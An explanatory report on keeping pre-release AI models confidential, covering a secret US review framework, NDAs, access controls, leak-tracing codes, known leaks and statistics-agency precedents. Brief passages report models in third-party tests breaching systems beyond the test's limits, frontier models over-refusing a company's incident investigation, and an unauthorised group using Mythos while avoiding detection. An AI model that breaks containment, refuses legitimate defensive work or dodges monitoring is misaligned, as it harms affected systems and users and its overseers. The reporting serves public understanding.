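On 14 July the White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security launched Gold Eagle, a standing body for coordinating with the AI industry. It took on the role of the clearinghouse called for in the June order, through which companies and agencies would find software flaws and organise repairs. Three days later CNBC reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the programme would also create a central government body with authority over which partners join a new model's launch, and that companies would need government approval first (summarised in Quartz, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, added that the requirement extended to the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak.

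The White House rejected this account. An official said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga, and pointed to the June order.

An index of withheld government documents suggests how officials and developers divided the work. The government gave the index to Protect Democracy on 30 October, and the small news site Bot Mutiny described it in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It includes 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The government says it is withholding these records because the names come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office.

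It appears that developers proposed names and officials cleared them. This fits OpenAI's statement that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, as well as the reports of customer-by-customer approval. It is harder to reconcile with a claim that the companies alone decided the scope of releases, unless they were free to admit partners whom officials had not cleared. The earliest record in the index dates from 25 June, a day before the restricted launches of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and more than a month before the framework was complete. The latest dates from 17 September, so the clearances continued after the June emergency. The index does not include the number of names officials turned down.

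Some critics regard the arrangement as a licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic became an implicit threat to every developer. OpenAI agreed to a "voluntary" limit two weeks later, after seeing what could happen to a company that fell out with the government. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have taken it. He objects to the government's power being unwritten. No public rule would stop officials from naming one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's.

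The arguments for calling the system voluntary are section 3(c) and the participants' agreement to the framework. No developer is known to have suffered for admitting a partner against the government's wishes. The only known use of legal force, the June directive, concerned foreign users and a reported jailbreak. But that directive cut off every customer's access to two products in a few hours, and a developer deciding whether to refuse a government request about its partners would have to consider that the government might do this again. The Atlantic Council also saw a risk for the government, since companies may stop sharing information about their models if officials can use it to restrict them.

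### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework at the White House with a larger group, which included Meta and Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026). The companies present agreed to the arrangement, and companies that weren't invited had to rely on press reports to learn about it.

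Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed at that meeting and cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said that it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two terms. It seems to have changed the definition in the June order, which mentioned only cyber capabilities and did not distinguish between open and closed models. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot check how the two definitions fit together. Many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to fall outside the framework. Several parts of the administration would share the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public form, which leaves developers little time to fix any faults reviewers find.

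Open models are exempt partly because access tiers depend on hosting. Officials could still review an open model before its developer publishes the weights, but the exemption lets a developer avoid both the review and the partner list by giving its model away. The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported for the Daily Signal that officials had told the industry they were considering whether to include open models.

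In September, The Information reported that companies wanting to become trusted partners did not know how to join the programme. Before the framework existed, the law-firm site WSGR Data Advisor had warned that the government might ask would-be partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could qualify, which mattered for bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

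Without suitable access, a company defending itself against an attack may have to use a foreign model. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models in July, the company had to turn to a Chinese model to investigate because American frontier models refused too many of its requests, according to the five senators' letter. The senators, writing on 3 August, worried that unpredictable restrictions would push other customers to Chinese models too. They asked the administration to explain within 30 days which standards and legal powers it was using, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could rebut or appeal a decision.

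Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the framework would change as the technology did. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy organisation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, since publishing the test could help people evade it. But he saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from left and right also called for publication.

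Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the framework, the participating companies and the legal basis as what it wanted. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News checked, and on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reviewed what remained unknown.

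The government responded on 30 October by withholding all 30 records, a total of 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, which came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. By Bot Mutiny's account, the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified national security information, which is a little surprising because the June order classified only the benchmarking process. When Axios asked about the framework in August, a White House official replied that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

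As of early December 2026, the text of the framework is not known to have been published, and no court is known to have ruled on the refusal. The government's reason for withholding the partner emails is still the best public clue to how an organisation gets on the list. If officials normally work from the customer lists that developers submit, an organisation must first persuade a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic to nominate it. A local utility that buys nothing from these developers would have no obvious way to do that.

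## How is confidentiality enforced?

Developers rely mostly on contracts to stop early users from sharing the model or what they learn about it. They back these contracts with technical limits on what users can see and copy.

### Contracts

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside evaluators. The evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which requires them to keep secret the terms of the agreement, the results they produce, and whatever they learn during the work about OpenAI's products, research, customers or finances. They may use this information only to do the work for OpenAI. They may publish non-commercial research only if OpenAI first approves it in writing, which gives the company some control over what the public learns.

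Some of these duties continue after general release. The outputs of any version that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date remain confidential. Evaluators often test a version without the usual refusals. OpenAI is unlikely ever to release that version, so evaluators may still need permission to quote its answers after the finished model is public. Under another excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they are trade secrets. Evaluators may use information that was already public, that they already had or that they worked out independently. They may also disclose information to obey a court order, but they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the case.

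The excerpts set no penalty for a breach. OpenAI would presumably have to sue or stop working with the evaluator.

Individual researchers have had simpler terms. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), written for safety researchers who wanted to try o3-mini and other upcoming models, allowed only safety research. Researchers could not share their access or use the model's outputs to train another model. Hosting alone cannot prevent such training, since anyone who can read the outputs can save them. OpenAI therefore reserved the right to review prompts and outputs and to cut off access without notice.

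When the recipient is a company, its staff can also leak information. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023), since replaced, allowed a customer to share confidential information only with employees, contractors and agents who needed to know it. The customer was responsible if any of them broke the rules, so it had a reason to police them.

Some confidentiality agreements are meant to keep attacks on a model secret more than the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first red-teamer to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one prompt that would get the model to answer all five questions in a biological safety test. The NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. The public could already use GPT-5.5 by then, but a published jailbreak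 would have helped anyone trying to misuse it.

Secrecy can do harm when it hides a flaw in someone else's software. Anthropic's agreements with the first Glasswing partners included confidentiality protections, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. The company said that the partners had asked for them and that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA". Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* reported. In May 2026 Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their membership and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion, according to teiss' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. Cloudflare,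 which runs internet infrastructure, soon published an account of how Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack.

The US government also takes on duties when it receives a model early. The White House order of June 2026 makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, use, nondisclosure and insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access will misuse it. The order leaves the details to a framework that officials completed in the summer but have withheld. Bot Mutiny gives its title as "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether officials may use a model for anything besides testing it, or what happens to an official who leaks. Because the order creates no enforceable rights, a developer could not sue under it after a leak, though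 other laws might give the developer a claim.

### Accounts, servers and reading rooms

Technical controls can prevent some leaks that a contract can only discourage. The most important control is hosting, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers even when testers use some grey-box or white-box tools. Testers can still describe or photograph what they see on the screen.

Other controls limit how much each person can see and for how long. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that shut down automatically, so that old passwords stop working when the test ends. Under "least privilege", each evaluator gets only the information the job requires. Someone testing a model's knowledge of viruses, for example, doesn't need to know how its cyber filters work. Audit trails record who connected to a server, which files they opened and what they did. They don't prevent a leak,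 but they narrow the list of suspects, as insider lists do in finance. Encrypted file transfer protects documents from outsiders but can't stop the intended recipient from leaking them.

Developers can also hide who has access. OpenAI maintains an "Early Access" area on the code-sharing site GitHub, where partners get experimental models and software under an NDA that binds both sides. The public can see that the area exists, but not its projects or members.

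Testers also have reason to keep their questions confidential, because a developer that stored them could train a later model on them. OpenAI has offered some evaluators "zero-data retention", under which it does not store their requests or the model's answers. But without a record of the answers, a developer is less able to trace a leak or investigate misuse.

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer's hardware, might ease this conflict. It can run a test on a model without showing the questions to the developer or the weights to the tester, and it releases only the results both sides have agreed to share. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before companies can rely on them widely. Enclaves also still require all parties to be online at the same time. OpenAI said in an older safety update that it was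 exploring confidential computing, a related technique, for the chips that run its models.

Testers' own computers need protection too. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it would review how it handles outside testing, after models in two evaluations had acted beyond the limits of the test. It planned to look at how testers isolate their systems, handle passwords and other credentials, monitor the model, decide when to stop, and report incidents. The main concern was damage to other people's systems, but a badly isolated test can also expose confidential material.

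Charnock and colleagues suggest reading rooms on the developer's premises for documents too sensitive to send, with escorts for visitors and background screening. Statistics agencies use a stricter version for reporters, called a lock-up. Another safeguard is separation of duties, which means nobody can complete a sensitive task alone. For example, one employee might approve a file's export and another carry it out, so a deliberate leak would need both. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use such measures, and cite bank and medicines regulators among their examples.

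All of this takes staff time, and AI companies may have few people with the right experience. Charnock and colleagues propose shortening negotiations with common standards and having one staff member coordinate each evaluation. Developers already impose some simpler rules on suppliers. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* forbid subcontractors to move customer data out of the customer's systems without written approval, and require them to keep proof of that approval. These measures do not apply to early testers.

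### Tracing a leaked copy

When a confidential document appears online, the developer can find out whose copy it was if every recipient had a slightly different one. For example, one sentence in a briefing might read "about 40 tests" in some copies and "roughly 40 tests" in others. This mark separates the recipients into two groups. A second mark makes four combinations and a third makes eight, so *k* marks can distinguish up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> recipients. A briefing for 200 people needs at least eight marks, which give 256 combinations. The developer records which combination each person received and checks the marks in the leaked copy against that record.

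Boneh and Shaw describe the weakness of this scheme in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*. Two recipients who compare their copies can see where they differ and change the wording in those places. Suppose one has the combination 01101001 and the other has 01011010. The combinations differ in the third, fourth, seventh and eighth places, so the recipients could publish a copy with 01111011, which belongs to neither of them. If the developer has handed out 200 of the 256 combinations at random, there is a 78% chance that 01111011 belongs to another recipient, whom the developer would then wrongly accuse.

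Longer codes rely on what the colluders cannot see. Amiri's thesis at Simon Fraser University sets out the usual assumption that a mark shared by all the colluders will also appear in the forged copy, because they have no way of knowing it is there. The code can also hide what the visible marks mean. One example has three recipients, A, B and C, and two groups of marks.

| Recipient | Every mark in group 1 | Every mark in group 2 |
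|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

If each group contains a single mark, A has 11 and C has 00. Together they can publish 01, which is B's copy, and B gets the blame. Suppose instead that each group has 100 marks, and the developer scatters all 200 through the document in a secret order. A and C can see that their copies differ in 200 places, but not which group each place belongs to. If they use A's wording in half of the places, about 50 of those will probably fall in each group. B's copy has A's wording nowhere in group 1 and everywhere in group 2, so the developer has no reason to suspect B. The developer can also identify both culprits, because the leaked copy contains 1s in group 1, which only A had, and 0s in group 2, which only C had.

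This protection requires many marks. In Boneh and Shaw's code, which resists coalitions of any size, the number of marks grows roughly with the cube of the number of recipients. The cube of 200 is 8 million, far more than a briefing could hold. A developer that expects only a few people to collude can use a much shorter code. In *Digital Fingerprinting Codes*, Barg, Blakley and Kabatiansky (2003) constructed codes that identify at least one member of a coalition up to a chosen size, with a chance of error that falls exponentially as the code gets longer. Even these codes suit software, images or video better than a two-page document.

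A recipient can defeat any of these codes by leaking the facts in new words, such as by telling a reporter that a model will launch on Thursday. The developer could give each recipient a different date, but then most of them would be working from false information. A match also shows only whose copy leaked, and someone may have stolen that copy from an honest recipient. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published do not mention marked copies, though a developer that marked its copies would have good reason not to disclose it.

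### Why sanctions bind unequally

Finding the source of a leak helps only if the developer can act against the leaker without doing itself too much harm. Contractors can usually be replaced. OpenAI ended its ties with Mixpanel, a supplier, after a data breach, according to a headline carried in IT Pro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, and then reviewed its other suppliers. A red-teamer who breaks an NDA risks losing the reward and any further invitations, while the company has other applicants to choose from.

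Employers have even more power over their own staff. The clearest documented sanction is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026. They had allegedly passed confidential company information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

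The researchers dispute this. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had objected to how he did it. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The three wrote that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not explain exactly what they had done. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether this was a serious breach or an ordinary part of working with an evaluator. The known punishment was the firing of OpenAI's employees, and neither report mentions any sanction against METR.

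A large customer is much harder to punish. If Anthropic had cut off a Glasswing partner such as Amazon or Microsoft over a leak, it could have lost sales through that company's cloud platform and left flaws unrepaired in software that millions of people use. Anthropic could have taken a milder step, such as removing one employee's account, but no such case is publicly known. Large customers can also influence the rules, as the Glasswing partners did when they asked for confidentiality.

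Developers have the least power over the US government. In June Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission to give Mythos 5 even to trusted partners (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). A company that caught an American official leaking could end its voluntary sharing of models, but it might need the government's goodwill for its next launch.

Foreign governments have less to threaten a developer with. ITPro reported that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 after withholding it from the UK AI Security Institute. There is no public evidence that Anthropic did so as punishment or that the institute had leaked anything. A developer could punish a foreign tester by withholding a model in the same way, but it would then launch without that tester's findings.

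## What has leaked, and by which routes?

Early access has given outsiders three things they were not entitled to: a model's weights, the use of a model on its developer's servers, and information about a model. A leak of the weights is the most serious, because anyone with a copy can train away the model's safeguards. A developer can cut off an intruder on its servers, but only if it notices the intrusion.

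| Leak | What escaped | Who was entitled to it | Route | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, March 2023 | Weights | Researchers approved by Meta | Someone posted a copy online | A week after Meta announced the model |
| Mistral, January 2024 | Weights of an older model | A few early customers | A customer's employee | Mistral confirmed it after three days |
| Sora, November 2024 | Use of a hosted model | Invited artists and other testers | Artists opened their access to the public | At once, because it was a protest |
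| Claude Mythos draft, March 2026 | Launch plans and other files | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic's own publishing system | After an unknown period |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a hosted model | About 50 organisations | A contractor's environment | After two weeks |

### Weights

Meta announced Llama, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. A week later someone posted a link to a full copy on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could do nothing about the ones people had already downloaded. Within days, programmers had the smallest version running on ordinary laptops.

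In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Meta that criminals could use Llama for fraud or malware. They were mostly worried about possible future harm, and it would be hard to trace a particular crime to the leaked copies. In July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, and let most businesses use them for free, rather than tightening control. It may have been planning to do so before the leak.

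One of the French company Mistral's models leaked through a customer. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it answered much like Mistral's own models. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had built the model on Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly.

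The leaked copy carried a watermark, but Mensch did not say whether it identified the customer. He suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, and didn't demand that Hugging Face take the model down. The model was already old, so the company had little to lose, and it may not have wanted a public fight with a customer.

Hosting the models would have prevented both leaks only if nobody outside had a copy of the files, as the earlier leak of Stable Diffusion showed.

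### Use of hosted models

On 26 November 2024, some of the artists OpenAI had invited to try its video generator, Sora, opened a web page where anyone could make short videos with it. The page gave the public access to the model but not to its weights, which OpenAI had kept to itself. In an open letter, the artists complained that hundreds of them were doing unpaid testing and publicity for a company valued at $150 billion, and that OpenAI had to approve each video before they could share it.

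OpenAI paused access to Sora for all testers after about three hours, including those who had nothing to do with the protest. It said that taking part was voluntary and that testers had no obligation to give feedback. The public could use the model for a few hours but got no lasting copy. OpenAI released Sora to paying customers on 9 December, less than two weeks later. The threat of losing early access does little to deter leaks when testers resent the terms and general release is close.

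Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. They belonged to a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased models, and they tried to avoid detection.

One member of the group that accessed Mythos had permission to use Anthropic's models because of contract work evaluating them for another company, according to the extract from Bloomberg's report in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The group used this permission and guessed where Anthropic hosted the new model, helped by details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that works with several AI developers. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s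 restricted Mythos AI model* describes the weakness as a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor. If this account is right, the contractor's permission allowed more access than the job required, which applying the principle of least privilege should have prevented.

The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so it almost certainly had access. It is less certain what the group did with the model. Bloomberg's source said that members had avoided cybersecurity requests and tried tasks such as building simple websites, to avoid detection by Anthropic. The source had an obvious reason to play down the danger, but if the claim is true, a monitor that flagged only dangerous requests would have missed them. The source also said that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which would mean the weakness went beyond Mythos.

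No attack using this access is publicly known. The only demonstrable damage is to confidence in Anthropic's controls. It came at an awkward time, because the company was in court with the Pentagon over being labelled a supply-chain risk. The Next Web noted that Anthropic's case rested partly on its claim that it carefully controls access to its best models.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's core systems. In late April, the trade site VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether the group had lost access. No conclusions from the investigation are known to have appeared since. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported that the security firm's experts wanted companies to examine their AI vendors more closely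 because the group had used ordinary, well-known techniques.

The security requirements that Anthropic set for new Glasswing members in June might not have stopped the April group, because the contractor's employer may not have been a member. Bloomberg did not name the company, and the contractor's work was evaluation, which can be done outside a partner programme.

In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, argued that if a random Discord group could reach Mythos, China must already have done so. That doesn't follow, because the group had a member with valid permissions, which most outsiders lack. But the case does show one possible route, since a foreign intelligence service could recruit or impersonate such a person.

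### Anthropic's own systems

Anthropic had leaked the model's existence two weeks before the group got access. On 26 March 2026, Fortune told the company that unpublished material from its website was open to the public. In *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, Nolan (2026) reported that there were close to 3,000 files. The software that Anthropic used to publish its blog made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve the files without logging in.

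The leaked files included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. According to Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), the draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It also set out the plan to give defenders access first. Other files described a retreat for European chief executives at an English country house, where guests would try unreleased Claude features. Anthropic then confirmed that it was already testing the model with early customers. None of those customers is known to have leaked anything.

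Anthropic closed off the files the same day and blamed "human error". It said the files did not involve customer data, its AI systems or its security architecture. Nobody has said publicly how long they had been open or how many people had read them. Two security researchers, one at LayerX Security and one at the University of Cambridge, had each found them. Rivals and attackers could have learned of the model and its launch plan before the official announcement, and investors could have traded on the news.

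Companies outside AI also make this kind of mistake. In 2018 Apple revealed the names of new iPhones in a file on its website hours before their launch. Nolan points out that AI coding tools now make such files easier to find, because the tools can search large collections and spot patterns in file names that a person might miss.

In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's own internal systems within 12 hours, according to the news-summary site AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes and messages between staff. Anthropic said they had not reached model weights or source code. It also said its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access that day. That is a much better response than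 the two weeks in April, although a company may find it easier to monitor its own systems than a vendor's.

### Suspected leaks to China

Two other reports from 2026 concern possible Chinese access to Mythos, but the public evidence for both is thin.

Shortly after Glasswing expanded in June, the White House asked Anthropic to remove a South Korean phone company over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that Wired identified the company as SK Telecom. SK Telecom denied the allegations. It had only seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, but other companies in its parent group have large Chinese interests. One of them, the chip maker SK hynix, had received Mythos in the same expansion.

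Nobody has shown that SK Telecom passed anything on, so this was a dispute about who should have early access. Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that officials considered export controls at the time but held off once Anthropic had revoked the company's access.

Days later the government imposed export controls. Officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). It was unclear which group this was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the controls with the company.

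Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarised the same report differently, saying the group was suspected of using the jailbreak Amazon found. That jailbreak worked on Fable 5, so if Fortune's version is correct, the group may have misused a public product without any leak from a trusted partner. If the group got into Mythos, it could have used the model's answers to train a copy, a technique called distillation.

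### How the risk grows with the list

Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "the more they add to this elite group", the more likely Mythos was to reach the wrong person. In a simple model, suppose each recipient independently has the same probability *p* of leaking. All *n* recipients then keep the secret with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which rises with *n*.

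The table gives this chance for three assumed values of *p* and three sizes of Glasswing: the 12 organisations named at launch (including Anthropic), all 52 or so early members, and the roughly 200 members after June.

| Recipients | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1% | 6% | 22% |
| 52 | 5% | 23% | 65% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 98% |

If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking (*p*), a leak becomes more likely than not once there are 139 recipients. But the results depend heavily on *p*, which is hard to estimate from known leaks because some leaks are never discovered. The public learned about the April group because someone talked to a reporter.

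Recipients are also usually organisations with many people. Lindner thought that thousands of people at the first partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview. If each of 52 organisations let 50 people use it, 2,600 people could leak it. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per person would then produce the same 23% chance of a leak as a risk of 0.5% per organisation. Limiting the number of users at each partner can therefore help as much as limiting the number of partners.

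The risk of a leak also grows with the length of access. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a given month, the chance of at least one leak among 52 recipients is 23% over one month and 54% over three. This is a problem for programmes like Glasswing, whose members need long access windows.

Real recipients differ in risk. A bank with a large security department is probably safer than a small contractor whose staff use their own computers. If one of the 52 recipients had a 20% chance of leaking and the rest stayed at 0.5%, the overall risk would rise from 23% to 38%, and that one recipient would add about as much risk as 45 ordinary ones. The developer would reduce its risk more by improving one such contractor's security or removing it than by turning away dozens of careful companies. But the contractor may not be on the developer's list if a partner or an evaluation firm hired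 it.

The risks are also linked, because developers share suppliers. In late July 2026, the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributed all the breaches to one issue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* identifies the cause as a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment, which let models running without cyber safeguards reach the internet. No outsider obtained a model, so these breaches were not leaks. But a fault in a shared supplier's systems could expose several developers' secrets in the same way, and the breach at Mercor did help outsiders find an Anthropic model.

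When developers share a supplier, leaks are rarer but much larger, which the simple formula doesn't account for. Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of a leak through a supplier. If they use four independent suppliers, there is a 19% chance that at least one developer suffers a leak, but only about a 1 in 160,000 chance that all four do. If they share one supplier, and any failure there exposes them all, both chances are 5%.

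The formula also leaves out leaks from the developer. If Anthropic's own publishing and internal systems had a 10% chance of leaking a secret, the total risk would be 31% with 52 outside recipients, 15% with 12, and 10% with none.

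## What have statistics agencies learned about letting some people see figures first?

Government statisticians have dealt with a simpler version of this problem for decades. Figures on inflation, jobs and economic output can move share prices and currencies within seconds, so anyone who sees them before publication could make money. Pre-release access is the right of named people to see such figures early. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) gave ministers and their advisers this access until 2017. Ending it let researchers compare how markets behaved before and after. The US government still shows its figures to the President early, but the Department of Labor has stopped showing them to reporters.

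### Britain's 24-hour rule

The Cabinet Office's *Pre-release Access to Official Statistics Order 2008* set the British rules. According to a later UK government review, it cut the maximum early access from five days to 24 hours.

The official responsible for a statistic could grant early access only if refusing would "significantly impede" someone's ability to answer questions or take action around the time of publication. The official also had to judge that the public benefit outweighed the damage to public trust, and to keep the number of recipients to a minimum. Ministers, heads of departments, others accountable for policy or public services, and their advisers could qualify. Access for anyone else, or for more than 24 hours, required an exceptional reason, which the official had to publish. Separate provisions covered the Bank of England and reporters, and officials could make reporters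 work in a secure room without communication equipment.

Recipients could not reveal a figure or hint at the size or direction of a trend. They could not use the figure for personal gain, or for political advantage beyond preparing their public response. If the figure could move markets, they had to sign a declaration first. By the time of publication, the official had to publish a list of the recipients' job titles and organisations. The order's only sanction was that officials could take a breach into account if the person asked for access again.

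The lists grew despite these rules. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, used freedom of information requests to count the people who saw gross domestic product (GDP) figures early. There were 10 or 11 from 2006 to 2009, 20 in 2010, 39 in 2011 and around 50 from 2015 to 2017. Each addition may have seemed reasonable, since another adviser could usually claim to need the figure.

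The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, thought ministers should see them no earlier than Parliament and the public, as its chair wrote in *Letter from Sir David Norgrove to John Pullinger 15 June 2017* (2017). The Royal Statistical Society, the statisticians' professional body, campaigned to abolish early access. In 2017 it published a manifesto and organised a letter to *The Times* with 114 signatures. In an earlier survey, two thirds of the public also wanted early access to end.

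From 1 March 2017, after leaks and early distribution of figures, the ONS gave fewer people early access to its statistics, and for less time, according to PoliticsHome's *Ministers' early access to official statistics comes to an end* (2017). By 15 June the head of the service, John Pullinger, had concluded that these tighter rules were not working, and he announced in *Letter from John Pullinger to Sir David Norgrove 15 June 2017* (2017) that pre-release access to ONS statistics would stop on 1 July.

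The decision applied only to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). On 20 July the Home Office's *Pre-release access to* (2017) still listed colleagues who had received finished crime statistics 24 hours early. The ONS can also still make exceptions, which it publishes, and has done so for a few people at the Bank of England when figures were due shortly before an interest-rate decision. According to HM Treasury's *Public Sector Finances National Statistics* (2017), Treasury ministers lost early access to the public finance figures, but the few Treasury staff who help compile them kept it.

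### The American rules and the press lock-up

The American rules come from the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985), usually called Directive No. 3. It requires agencies to publish the most important economic indicators at times announced in advance. There are now 36 of these indicators, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*.

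Under the US government's Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, an agency sends its figures, once they are ready, to the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, who passes them on to the President. The directive doesn't limit how many hours before publication this can happen. Everyone else given early access must agree to the agency's security conditions and can see the figures no more than 30 minutes before publication. Officials used to have to wait an hour after publication before commenting, so that the public could read the figures before hearing a political interpretation. The Office of Management and Budget's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) cut this wait to 30 minutes.

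Agencies add stricter rules for their own staff. At the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes GDP, *Security and Release Procedures*, a memo from the bureau's director (Arora, 2025), limits employees to the figures their work requires. Anyone who knows part of a major indicator must stop trading shares, bonds and currencies until publication. The bureau can remove employees who use early figures for personal gain. When it gives figures to other officials or reporters under embargo, it logs each person's name, what they received and when. The memo does not require the bureau to publish this log, so the public learns less than it did from the British lists.

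Reporters received the figures in a lock-up at the Department of Labor, a sealed room from which nothing may be sent before the release time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explained that they wrote their stories on disconnected computers while staff monitored the room for signals. The computers were reconnected at the moment of release. The lock-up gave reporters time to understand a complicated report and ask questions, so that the first stories would be accurate.

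The lock-up room had security gaps. Kurov and colleagues recount that one person used a phone during a lock-up, and that news organisations had installed their own equipment, which the department's staff could not fully check. In July 2012 the department banned bags, coats, phones and reporters' own pens, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. It had originally planned to make reporters write on government computers too. The committee's director, Lucy Dalglish, objected that this would cross the First Amendment's line between the press and the government.

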